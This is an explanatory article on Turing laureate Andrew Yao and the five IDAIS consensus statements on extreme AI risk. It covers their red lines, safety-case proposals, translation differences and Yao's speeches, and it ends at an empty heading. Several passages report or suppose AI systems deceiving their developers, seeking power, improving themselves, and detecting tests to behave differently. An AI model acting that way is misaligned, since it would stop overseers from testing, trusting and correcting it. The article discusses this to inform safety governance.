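# Andrew Chi-Chih Yao and the International Dialogues on AI Safety statements on extreme AI risk

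## Who Andrew Yao is and how the dialogues work

Andrew Chi-Chih Yao (姚期智) is a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing who won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. He founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) with the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. IDAIS is a series of invitation-only meetings of scientists and governance experts that began in October 2023. At each meeting, participants agree on a consensus statement, which they sign as individuals and which binds no government or company. The fifth and latest meeting was in London in April 2026, and Yao has signed all five statements.

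In the first statement, the signatories wrote that within decades AI may pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. One way this could happen is through loss of control, when people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Most of the statements' recommendations concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Many of the recommendations depend on red lines, which are capabilities that no AI system should have and actions that none should take.

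### Yao's work and posts

The Association for Computing Machinery gave Yao the 2000 Turing Award for his work on the theory of computation, including pseudorandom number generation, cryptography and communication complexity, according to Tsinghua University's *Turing Award goes to Professor Yao* (2001). Pseudorandom number generation stretches a short random input into a long string that no efficient program can tell from true randomness. Communication complexity, a field Yao started, is the study of the least interaction that two or more parties need to carry out a computation together, according to the University of Illinois' *Andrew Chi-chih Yao*.

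He was then a professor at Princeton, where he worked from 1986 until he moved to Tsinghua in 2004, according to the Kyoto Prize's *Andrew Chi-Chih Yao*. He is now dean of Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and its College of Artificial Intelligence, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). He is also dean of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, a research institute that co-hosted the fourth dialogue.

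Yao's Turing Award shows his standing, but it is no evidence that he judges the dangers of AI well, because the prize-winning work did not concern them. *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025) described him as the only Chinese winner of the prize and a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. There were few better candidates for anyone seeking a Chinese scientist who already had the respect of Western computer scientists and ran large institutions in China.

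### Track-two dialogue and the Pugwash model

Diplomats would call IDAIS a track-two dialogue, a meeting on an international problem between people who do not officially represent their governments. Participants may know officials well, but they speak for themselves. In a "track 1.5" meeting, officials also attend, in an unofficial capacity.

*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, examines what such a meeting on AI might achieve and how it might backfire. The report is dated 31 October 2023, the day the first IDAIS statement came out. Fynn Heide signed that statement, was its press contact and now heads the organisation that runs the series. The report is therefore much more useful as a guide to how people close to IDAIS thought about such meetings than as an outside assessment. Guest, Aird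 and Heide acknowledged that they had limited experience of AI safety dialogues. They drew on past scientific meetings and on handbooks of track-two practice, most of which concern violent conflict.

They hoped a dialogue might spread concern about AI safety, and understanding of it, among people with influence over AI in several countries. They also hoped it might be a step towards cooperation that needs governments, such as a treaty or a global regulator. Publishing a summary also matters because American and Chinese developers both have an excuse to ignore safety if each expects the other side to ignore it. A public text showing that experts in both countries are worried weakens that excuse, but only if decision-makers believe the experts are sincere and have some influence at home.

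That condition is hard to meet in the Chinese case. Guest and colleagues expected participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government connections than their American counterparts, which could limit what they felt able to say and affect how others interpreted it. These connections could also help, since a scientist with official contacts can take the message to them. Guest and colleagues also advised making sure that participants understand the limits of one another's influence. Otherwise, trust suffers when a participant's university or company does something that conflicts with what that participant said at the meeting.

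The paper warned that talking about powerful AI might leave participants more excited about building it than worried about its risks. People at home might accuse participants of improper dealings with a rival country, and officials might resent what looks like private citizens conducting foreign policy. Participants might also accidentally reveal technical insights that help others build more capable systems. To guard against this, the paper proposed keeping discussions conceptual and barring participants from sharing technical specifics. It also favoured inviting people from third countries so that the event would look less like a contest between the United States and China.

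Supporters of IDAIS see the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons as a precedent. Nathan Gardels gave an admiring account of their history in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell issued a manifesto that called on scientists from East and West to meet as members of one species and warn of the nuclear danger. About thirty scientists did so in 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Gardels credited the conferences that followed with influencing the treaties that restricted nuclear tests, the spread of nuclear weapons and missile defences, and the later agreements against biological and chemical arms. Pugwash won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Gardels is not a neutral source on IDAIS, because he edits the magazine *Noema* and co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice dialogue.

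Guest and colleagues drew a more mixed picture of Pugwash from historians. Some governments and groups thought the conferences were too friendly to communism, others thought they were too hostile, and both avoided ideas that came out of them. Heavy funding from Cyrus Eaton, whom Americans saw as biased towards communism, hurt the conferences' credibility in the United States. The Johnson administration avoided them for fear of political attack. Soviet participants had closer ties to their government than Americans had to theirs, and Guest and colleagues expected much the same of Chinese participants in AI dialogues. National loyalties never disappeared, but the belief that scientists could rise above them seems to have helped preserve goodwill in bad years.

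The Pugwash precedent supports a modest hope. Unofficial meetings can keep rivals' experts in contact and put ideas in front of governments, but governments negotiated the treaties, and nobody can say very precisely how much Pugwash contributed to them. The comparison is also loose because Gardels trusted "disinterested scientists" to act as a counterweight to the companies that build AI, yet people from AI companies have also signed IDAIS statements.

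### How IDAIS began and who runs it

The four founders called the first meeting for 18–20 October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. More than twenty scientists and governance experts attended from China, the United States, Canada, Britain and elsewhere in Europe, according to a Chinese-language report by Tsinghua University. Their statement came out on 31 October in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), just before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The timing suited one of the meeting's purposes, which FAR.AI Staff (2023) described in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* as informing intergovernmental processes.

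Two accounts of this first dialogue contain small errors. Gardels placed it at Bletchley Park, probably confusing it with the summit, but the organisers and Tsinghua both say it was at Ditchley. FAR.AI's list of events in *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* dates the meeting to 31 October, which is the date of the press release.

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, organised and facilitated the 2023 event in partnership with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (Russell's research group at Berkeley) and the Ditchley Foundation. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped develop the event and then founded the Safe AI Forum, which has run the series since. The Forum began as a project inside FAR.AI. In *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), FAR.AI announced that the separation was complete and that its chief executive, Adam Gleave, had joined the Forum's board in a personal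 capacity.

The case of Cyrus Eaton shows why it matters who pays for the dialogues. The Forum says it takes no money from corporate AI labs. One known funder is the Packard Foundation, an American charity. Its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants for the dialogues of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. Local partners have changed from meeting to meeting.

### Yao's role at each meeting

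News reports and university pages often use "founder", "initiator" and "convener" interchangeably for Yao. Founding refers to starting the series in 2023, while convening refers to calling a particular meeting. The evidence that Yao convened a meeting varies a good deal from one meeting to the next.

| Meeting | Date | Place | Hosts and partners | Yao's documented role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 18–20 October 2023 | Ditchley Park | FAR.AI, Center for Human-Compatible AI, Ditchley Foundation | Convener and signatory |
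| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Aman Summer Palace | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | Signatory |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Casa dei Tre Oci | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Signatory; convener according to one caption |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Signatory; dean of a host institute |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Royal Society | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Signatory |

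The evidence is firmest for the Oxford dialogue. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI and Tsinghua all named the same four people as its conveners, and Yao is listed as a signatory.

No such claim exists for the Beijing dialogue. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) names the two hosts and lists Yao as an attendee, but does not name a convener. *AI Safety in China #13*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, an organisation that follows Chinese AI safety work, lists him as one of 24 signatories. The Chinese host was the Beijing Academy of AI, which Yao does not head.

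Venice is less clear than it looks. FAR.AI published a photograph of Russell, Yao, Bengio and Zhang with *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, and the caption has the four men as conveners of that meeting. A photograph of the same four, in the same order, also accompanies Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是"全球公共产品",全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), where the Chinese caption has them as initiators of the dialogues as a whole. Either both descriptions are true or somebody turned "founders" into "conveners" in a caption. (FAR.AI's release also has the meeting starting on 6 September; Tsinghua has the 5th.)

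Yao's institutional role was larger in Shanghai, the only one of the five meetings that an institute under him formally hosted. Gu Yu (2025), in *"AI教父"辛顿, 姚期智等科学家*, a report for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, named the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute first among the three hosts and reported that Yao attended and signed. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that summer's events in Shanghai also lists him as a signatory. Neither account names a convener, and the institute's role as host does not establish that Yao chose the subject or the guests.

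Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the dates and venue of the London meeting and again presents Yao as one of the four founders and a signatory. Tsinghua reported that Heide had led a delegation to the College of Artificial Intelligence a month before the meeting and discussed AI safety with Yao and others. The organisers and Yao were evidently in touch between meetings, but Tsinghua did not describe the visit as preparation for London.

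### What a signature means

People sign the statements as individuals, and signing is optional. Tsinghua's report on the first dialogue says that only some of those present signed, and the published list has nineteen names, including Gleave and Heide. The organisers print each signatory's post beside their name, which lends weight to the text, but the signature does not commit their university or company to anything. People from two Chinese AI companies, Zhipu AI and ByteDance, signed the Beijing statement, but Concordia AI pointed out that the companies had not committed to any concrete safety measure because the text contained no binding requirements.

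Signing a statement also doesn't prove that someone would defend every line of it alone. The Oxford statement calls on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, signed it, but some months later argued in his own name for at least 10 or 15 per cent. Concordia AI noted that Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the four founders, had also signed the statement but asked for less than a third. A statement is therefore good evidence of what Yao was willing to put his name to in public, but weaker evidence of what he would have written himself.

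The dialogues are not entirely separate from government either. According to Concordia AI, the signatories in Beijing included British government officials and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs. Yao signed as a professor and dean.

No public record shows who drafted which passage of any of the five statements. Tsinghua wrote only that the scientists and governance experts in London drafted and signed their statement together, and FAR.AI wrote that participants in Venice spent the first half of the event developing theirs. The omission may be deliberate. Guest and colleagues advised organisers to keep confidential who said what, partly so that people could speak freely and so that a good proposal would not become controversial because of who made it, though they accepted that this might reduce accountability.

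Comparing texts does not establish who shaped the wording. Guest and colleagues suggested that participants might discuss licences for the largest training runs, safety evaluations before release and the tracking of computing clusters. The Oxford signatories asked for registration of powerful models, independent audits and the monitoring of large data centres. The similarity could reflect the organisers' influence, but Guest and colleagues had taken their list from prominent proposals already in circulation, and any well-read participant could have brought the same ideas to Ditchley. Yao's influence on the wording therefore cannot be measured. His signature does not show whether he argued for whole paragraphs or accepted a draft as it stood.

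## What the five statements call for

Yao signed all five statements, whose requests range from mandatory registration of powerful AI models in 2023 to release delays set by law in 2026. The Oxford signatories introduced most of the ideas, and later meetings developed some in detail and dropped others.

### Oxford: registration, audits and shutdown

The Oxford signatories began by warning that people could easily get around the safety filters on existing models, and that such models might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. They also warned of loss of control, and said that even systems that do what their designers intend could weaken existing institutions. Because of these dangers together, they warned of an existential risk "in the coming decades", in the text that the Center for Human-Compatible AI published.

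Many of their proposals for governments were meant to reveal what developers were doing. The registration rule would apply to anyone who created, sold or used a model above a certain capability level, including open-source copies and derivatives. Governments would monitor large data centres and track AI incidents. The independent audits would cover frontier developers' information security as well as the safety of their models. Developers would also have to give the authorities their risk assessments and, more unusually, predictions of how their systems would behave in outside tests and after release. A regulator could treat wrong predictions as a sign that a company did not understand its own model.

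The most drastic request concerned red lines, though the signatories did not yet list any. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy. Developers would have to satisfy regulators that a model would not cross one before releasing it, and also during training for the most advanced models. It is hard to see how the shutdown rule could work for an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run its trained parameters, and a government cannot recall copies from private computers around the world. The signatories wanted governments to cooperate on a shutdown capacity but did not explain how it would reach those copies.

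The signatories asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and asked government agencies to fund academic and non-profit safety work in at least the same proportion.

### Beijing: the red lines as rules

The list of red lines came five months later, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The five lines include more than one kind of rule.

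| Red line | What no AI system should do | What the rule limits |
|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | An ability |
| Power seeking | Take actions that unduly increase its power and influence | An action |
| Weapons | Substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction or breach the biological or chemical weapons conventions | An effect on what people can do |
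| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial loss or similar harm | An ability |
| Deception | Be able to mislead designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other lines | An ability |

A developer can test for a forbidden ability before releasing a model, and so can learn that it has crossed the cyberattack line before an attack happens. But proving that a model lacks an ability is difficult, because a model that fails a test may succeed with better instructions or tools. The wording also leaves open whether a model that has the skill but refuses to use it counts as "able". This matters a lot for open-weight models, since users can often remove the refusals.

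The red line on power-seeking avoids these problems because it concerns what a system does, but a breach can be detected only after the system has acted, in a test or in the world. The line also depends on the word "unduly". An AI agent that asks for access to another database to finish its task gains a little power, and the signatories gave no test for when such a gain becomes undue. In their press release, the organisers blurred the distinction between what a system does and what it can do. In *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, FAR.AI described the statement as advocating a ban on developing systems that "can" do these things, including seeking power. That would be a far broader rule, because almost any capable agent could seek power.

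The deception line protects the tests for the other four, because a good test result means little if a model can hide its abilities. This also makes it the hardest line to enforce, since a model that has crossed it may well pass the test for deception too.

The Beijing signatories wanted developers to carry the burden of proof, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. They repeated the requests for registration and for a third of research budgets, but now wanted registration to cover training runs as well as models, with a threshold based on computing power or capability. Computing power is easier to measure than capability, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts.

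The signatories' main idea for enforcement was to make a country's access to global markets depend on an international audit of whether its domestic rules met global standards. This would give governments a commercial reason to regulate, but the largest markets would have to agree on the standards and shut out countries that fell short. The signatories did not specify who would run the audit. They called the five red lines a non-exhaustive list and promised to build on it at later dialogues, but neither the Venice nor the London statement added a red line.

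### Does AI-assisted research cross the self-improvement line?

The first red line has become the most topical because AI systems now help build their successors. The signatories counted "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities" as self-improvement, so a model that helps build its successor can fall under the red line even if its own parameters don't change.

The best public evidence concerns Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks from August to October 2026 studying whether AI was accelerating the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed internal data on performance, computing and staffing, along with employee surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on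 well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica reported that the pace was 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's evaluators disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative.

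Even if the true figure is at the top of that range, it does not show that Anthropic's systems have crossed the red line. The company's researchers still run the research with AI's help, so humans are both approving and assisting the work. But the red line concerns what a system could do without people, and METR measured how fast people and AI systems work together. A direct test would be to give a model computing power but no human help and see whether it could produce a better model. The acceleration makes success in such a test more likely, but it does not show that any model would pass.

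The exception itself is also unclear. If an AI system does all the research for a new model and a manager only signs it off, the system has human approval but no human assistance. On a strict reading it has crossed the line, because the exception requires both, but on a looser reading it has not, because a human still controlled the decision. The signatories also did not define "assistance", which might mean designing experiments or merely keeping the data centre running. As AI does more of the research, a developer could stay within the looser reading almost indefinitely by having a person approve each new model.

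In autumn 2026, campaigners were still urging governments to limit recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same. Three civil-society organisations, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, called for this limit in their *Statement on RSI 2026*, published during the UN General Assembly.

### Venice: early warnings, safety cases and verification

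A rule that applies only once a system is dangerous may come too late. According to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the Venice participants worked on enforcing the Beijing red lines, which led to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). Everyone can benefit from a public good whether or not they paid for it, so each country has a reason to leave the cost to others. The Oxford signatories had already used the phrase. The Venice participants concluded from it that states should treat AI safety as an area for cooperation, separate from their rivalry over AI capabilities.

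They made three proposals. For emergencies, an international body would bring together national AI safety authorities and ensure that each state adopted a minimum set of measures, including model registration, disclosure and tripwires (signs of danger agreed in advance). The authorities would report incidents and prepare contingency plans. Market access could again serve as a reward or penalty.

The second proposal, a safety assurance framework, would set early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability showing that a model may be close to crossing a red line. Models below these thresholds would need only limited testing, while developers of models above them would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough to use. States could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model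 further or released it. After release, automatic checks would test whether the assumptions in the safety case still held, and would shut the model down if someone used it outside the conditions it was designed for.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) illustrates how such a threshold might work. Anthropic had set its own early-warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Crossing such a threshold is a reason for closer scrutiny, but does not mean that disaster is near. Deciding whether a model has crossed it takes judgement, which supports the Venice signatories' request for independent auditors with access to a developer's staff, systems and records.

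Taken literally, the safety case requirement would prevent developers from releasing models above the thresholds until the science of controlling them improved. The Venice signatories wanted a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community, because tests give only a rough understanding of a model. But they also wrote that the science needed to control such advanced systems did not exist. They never said they wanted a pause, and some may have expected regulators to accept weaker arguments in the meantime.

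Their third proposal was a set of funds for independent research on safety and verification, meaning methods that let outsiders check whether claims about AI safety are true. Governments would first use these methods to check developers' test results and safeguards. Later they might use them to check one another's claims, including declarations of large training runs. Possible tools include audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. The methods would have to protect privacy and security, since companies and governments are unlikely to accept inspections that expose their most valuable systems.

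### Shanghai and London: dangers already visible

The signatories in Shanghai wrote that some existing AI systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", in a sentence that Concordia AI quoted as a sign of greater urgency. Gu Yu reported that they cited evidence of AI systems deceiving their developers to argue that systems more intelligent than people might escape human control or serve criminals. The evidence makes that worry more reasonable, but inferring a future model's escape from a current model's misbehaviour is still forecasting. The quoted sentence also does not establish that any system has crossed the Beijing deception line, which requires a system to be able to mislead people *consistently*.

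Concordia AI summarised the signatories' three requests as safety assurance from frontier developers, commitments to verifiable global red lines for behaviour, and investment in research on AI that is safe by design. The first continues the work from Venice. The second moves away from Beijing's emphasis on abilities, since outsiders can observe behaviour more directly than they can prove that an ability is absent. Safe-by-design research aims to build safety into a system from the start, so that developers rely less on safeguards added afterwards. Shanghai was the first dialogue to make alignment and human control its main subject, but the Oxford signatories had already asked for both, so Gu exaggerated when he described the Shanghai statement as the first to call for them.

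The London signatories shifted their focus again, to people who misuse AI. In the text on Tsinghua University's website, they predicted that non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within the next year". They based this on what frontier systems could already do, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. The year ends in April 2027, but the prediction will be hard to assess even then because the signatories did not specify which capabilities they meant.

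Most of this danger falls outside the Beijing red line on cyberattacks, which covers only attacks that a system can carry out "autonomously", not those in which a criminal directs it step by step. The London signatories, who did not mention red lines, asked governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. During the delay, developers would give trusted defenders early access so they could fix weaknesses before attackers found them. The signatories wanted a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone" to set these duties, but did not specify which countries or companies would join it.

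The signatories next addressed biological misuse. They wrote that within two years frontier systems had gone from well below PhD-level experts to above them on open-ended questions, experimental protocols and laboratory troubleshooting. The evidence on amateurs was weaker, but by mid-2025 AI could help them with some steps of laboratory work. The signatories asked for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids, and for oversight similar to laboratory safety levels, with stricter rules for models that are more useful for dangerous biology.

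They gave open-weight models special treatment because nobody can undo their release. This is one reason for the delays, which are a more realistic answer than Oxford's plan to shut down every copy. For biology, they also proposed filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data. They accepted that this would only slow the spread of such knowledge, since someone could later train the model on the missing material, so they also wanted governments to protect the most worrying pathogen datasets.

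### What changed between the statements

| Statement | Danger named first | Time horizon | Money for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | Misuse by malicious actors | Existential risk in the coming decades | A third of developers' AI research budgets; at least the same proportion from governments |
| Beijing | Misuse, then loss of control | Catastrophe within our lifetimes | At least a third from developers and government funders |
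| Venice | Loss of control | Human-level AI within decades, perhaps imminently | Global funds growing to a "significant fraction" of AI research spending |
| Shanghai | Deception and loss of control | Some systems undermine controls today | Investment in safe-by-design research |
| London | Cyberattacks by non-state actors | Within the next year | Public investment, with no set share |

The dates in the third column refer to different events, so they should not be read as a single forecast that shrank from decades to a year. The Oxford signatories were writing about a threat to human survival, and the London signatories about criminals with better hacking tools. The London signatories treated loss of control as one of the broader risks still ahead and gave no date for it. The signatories may have become more worried about extinction between 2023 and 2026, but these dates don't show whether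 they did.

The spending request became weaker. Outsiders could check whether a company spent a third of its research budget on safety, at least if it published detailed enough accounts. A "significant fraction" of global spending is vaguer and places no particular duty on any one company. The London signatories still wanted governments to fund safety research but did not suggest how much.

The duties on developers became more legal in form, though the change is smaller than London's wording suggests. The Oxford proposal already included mandatory registration and would have required developers to satisfy regulators before a release. The Venice signatories wanted to build on companies' voluntary promises to add safeguards as their models improved, but they also wanted states to mandate testing. London added a legal basis for delaying a release at an agreed threshold. In one respect it gave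 companies more influence than Oxford had, because developers would help governments set that threshold.

### Differences between the English and Chinese versions

The Chinese and English texts sometimes make different claims. Tsinghua's pages label the English versions of the Venice and London statements as the originals and the Chinese versions as official translations, so the English is the better guide to what those participants agreed to. The Center for Human-Compatible AI published the English and Chinese versions of the Oxford statement one after the other without calling either a translation.

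The best-known sentence of the Oxford statement is firmer in Chinese. In English, AI "may pose" an existential risk, while the Chinese uses 将 ("will"). A risk is only a possibility in either case, but the Chinese wording expresses more confidence that it will arise. Another difference is less noticeable but matters more in practice. The English says developers "should" demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction that their systems will not cross red lines. The Chinese says they "must" (必须) do so to obtain regulators' approval, which is much closer to a licensing system. The Chinese also changes safety from a "global public good" to a common interest (共同利益), losing the economic argument about who pays. The Chinese text of the Venice statement restored the concept of a public good with the standard term 全球公共产品.

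The English version of the Venice statement lists loss of control before malicious use, but the Chinese translation lists misuse first. The translation also replaces "imminently" with the weaker "sooner" in describing when experts expect human-level AI. The translators used several expressions for "safety case", including one that means "safety report", so a Chinese reader could easily miss that the same technical requirement recurs throughout the framework.

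The London figures differ by roughly a factor of ten between the English and Chinese versions, in opposite directions. The English puts "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, and the Chinese puts hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. A conversion error may have caused this, since Chinese counts large numbers in units of ten thousand and a hundred million, but no correction accompanies the text. One warning about damage is stronger in Chinese and another is weaker. Some damage that is "now likely" in English is already "difficult to avoid" (难以避免) in Chinese, but the significant damage that is "likely" in the coming year in English is 可能 in Chinese, which usually means "may". Because the changes go in both directions, they give little support to the idea that someone systematically softened the warnings for a Chinese audience.

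The definition of a non-state actor could matter more than the numbers if governments acted on the statement. The English footnote covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that have the intent and capacity to misuse AI. The Chinese version covers actors without government authorisation. A private hacking group working for a government could fall under the English definition but would be excluded from the Chinese one.

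## What Yao has said and done about AI risk

Yao's speeches and interviews show his own views better than the consensus statements do, because he did not have to agree on the wording with other scientists. His bluntest remarks go further than any statement he signed, but he has said far less about what governments and companies should do.

### Speeches and interviews, 2023–2026

The Center for Human-Compatible AI's press release for the Oxford dialogue in October 2023 included a remark from each of the four founders. Bengio called on developers to demonstrate safety before they train and deploy a system, and Russell said that developers who could not do this should not build or deploy one. Yao did not set this condition, but stressed that people should "work together as a global community to ensure the safe progress of AI".

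Yao was much blunter in July 2024 at the World AI Conference, a large annual event in Shanghai. He said that people had found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves. "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said, and he expected a lot of destruction, either from the machines themselves or from malicious people. The quotation comes from *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Yao did not say how likely extinction was or when it might happen. But he made these remarks at a conference in China, which counts against the suspicion that Chinese scientists talk about extinction only to please foreigners.

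He was more diplomatic in Paris in February 2025, at a side event of the AI Action Summit, an intergovernmental meeting. According to Guangming Online's *"人工智能技术及其应用进展"专题边会在巴黎举行*, he said that low-cost models like those of the Chinese company DeepSeek brought new possibilities for innovation and new risks. He added that international cooperation on safety already had good foundations, and that safety research was flourishing in China. Asked about poorer countries, he proposed sending their students and scholars to train in more advanced ones. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor, gave a starker warning that day and said he wanted powerful systems to undergo safety reviews before release, as medicines do.

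In June 2025 Yao warned, "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." He also called for attention to "existential risks". The South China Morning Post reported his remarks on 24 June, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI was collecting signs of Chinese willingness to cooperate, so it had reason to pick striking lines. For deception to lead to a catastrophe, a system would also need a harmful aim and the means to pursue it.

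A month later Yao told Jin, of the news service Yicai, that the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, was arriving faster than expected. He cited other experts' argument that people might struggle to control such systems, and said that safety was especially important because AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms. He said nobody could predict how AI would change society, but that people everywhere could live better if safety governance went well.

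At the same Shanghai conference, Yao also raised the concern that the digital divide would grow if a few countries or companies kept AI development to themselves, and he called for fairer access (zhangxinyue, 2025, *Shanghai Kicks Off 2025 WAIC, Spotlighting Innovation, Ethics, and International Collaboration*). This aim can conflict with safety, because publishing a model's parameters gives access to criminals as well as poorer countries.

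By July 2026 Yao was talking mostly about what AI could do for research. At one of his appearances at that year's World AI Conference, he warned that even MIT and Tsinghua could fall behind if their staff and students were slow to adapt to working with AI, as Wang Shihan (2026) reported for China Newsweek in *知名院士，发出警醒* ("Well-known academician sounds a warning"). In China Daily's *Experts weigh in on AI* (2026), he called AI for science the most promising direction for the next three to five years. He listed AI safety among several areas worth exploring, along with quantum AI, reliable large-scale systems and "AI for AI".

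Yao did not define "AI for AI", but it probably means using AI to build better AI, which is close to what the first Beijing red line restricts. He could consistently support both this work and the red line as long as people approve the work and take part in it, but it is a little odd that he listed it among exciting prospects without mentioning the limit. These remarks are poor evidence that he had stopped worrying, because he had signed the London statement earlier that year and the forums that invited him in July were about science and education.

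### The argument about guarantees

Yao's remark to Yicai about guarantees is the closest he came in these speeches and interviews to giving a technical reason for concern. When computer scientists prove that a sorting algorithm works, the proof covers every possible list, including those nobody will ever try. They can also prove a limit on the number of comparisons it makes, which for merge sort is at most about *n* log₂ *n* for *n* items. Such proofs are possible because people wrote the algorithm's steps and can define exactly what a sorted list is.

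Neither is true of a large language model. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, and nobody writes down the rules that result. Nobody has an exact definition of "honest" or "harmless" that a proof could start from, either. Researchers can prove narrow facts about small networks, such as that no slight change to a particular image will change the label the network gives it, but these methods don't extend to the general behaviour of a frontier model. Developers therefore rely on tests, which cover only the cases they thought of.

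In Yao's own field, a guarantee has to hold against an opponent. Cryptographers call a pseudorandom generator *G* secure if, for every efficient test *D*, the difference

|Pr[*D*(*G*(*s*)) = 1] − Pr[*D*(*r*) = 1]|

is negligible, where *s* is the generator's short random input and *r* is a truly random string as long as its output. The guarantee covers even tests that nobody has invented yet. A regulator would like to know something similar about an AI model, for instance that no prompt will get it to help with a biological weapon. Safety testers can report only that the prompts they tried did not work. Someone who spent decades on the first kind of claim would naturally find the second kind thin.

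The lack of a proof does not show that a system is dangerous. Regulators approve new medicines based on trials, without a mathematical proof that they are safe. But unlike a medicine, a sufficiently capable model might detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Yao's worry about deception therefore makes his point about guarantees much stronger, because deception undermines the tests that have to replace proofs.

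Yao returned to theory in a talk on the power and limits of AI on 19 July 2026, which Hu Hanyan (2026) reported for the Chinese news outlet The Paper in *姚期智：如果未来5-10年量子AI登场，人类将获得全新的认知工具*. He said that an AI system, however much data it has, is still a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with a dataset added. It therefore cannot solve the halting problem, which asks for a method that can tell whether any given program will eventually stop. He also gave two examples of security that AI could not defeat: ElGamal, an encryption method based on a mathematical assumption, and quantum key distribution, which uses the laws of physics to protect the exchange of secret keys. Yao considered understanding such limits vital to governing AI safely.

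These limits offer less protection than they may seem to. An AI system does not need to solve the halting problem to deceive its developers or help a terrorist. The same mathematics restricts the people checking the system, because no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever do a given harmful thing. Developers could avoid this restriction only by building systems in a form that allows proofs about their behavior. The encryption examples are also narrow. ElGamal is secure only if the mathematical problem it relies on is hard, and a large quantum computer could solve that problem. Even perfect encryption does not stop an attacker from tricking an employee into handing over a password.

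Yao did not propose a technical remedy for an unsafe model in any of these remarks. Hu reported that Yao advised treating AI as a partner that makes mistakes and building mechanisms to filter them out, but Yao was talking about errors in research. A filter built for accidental errors may not catch deliberate deception. The Beijing signatories asked for quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, an idea that would suit a theorist like Yao, but nobody has reported that it came from him.

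### How the solo remarks compare with the signed texts

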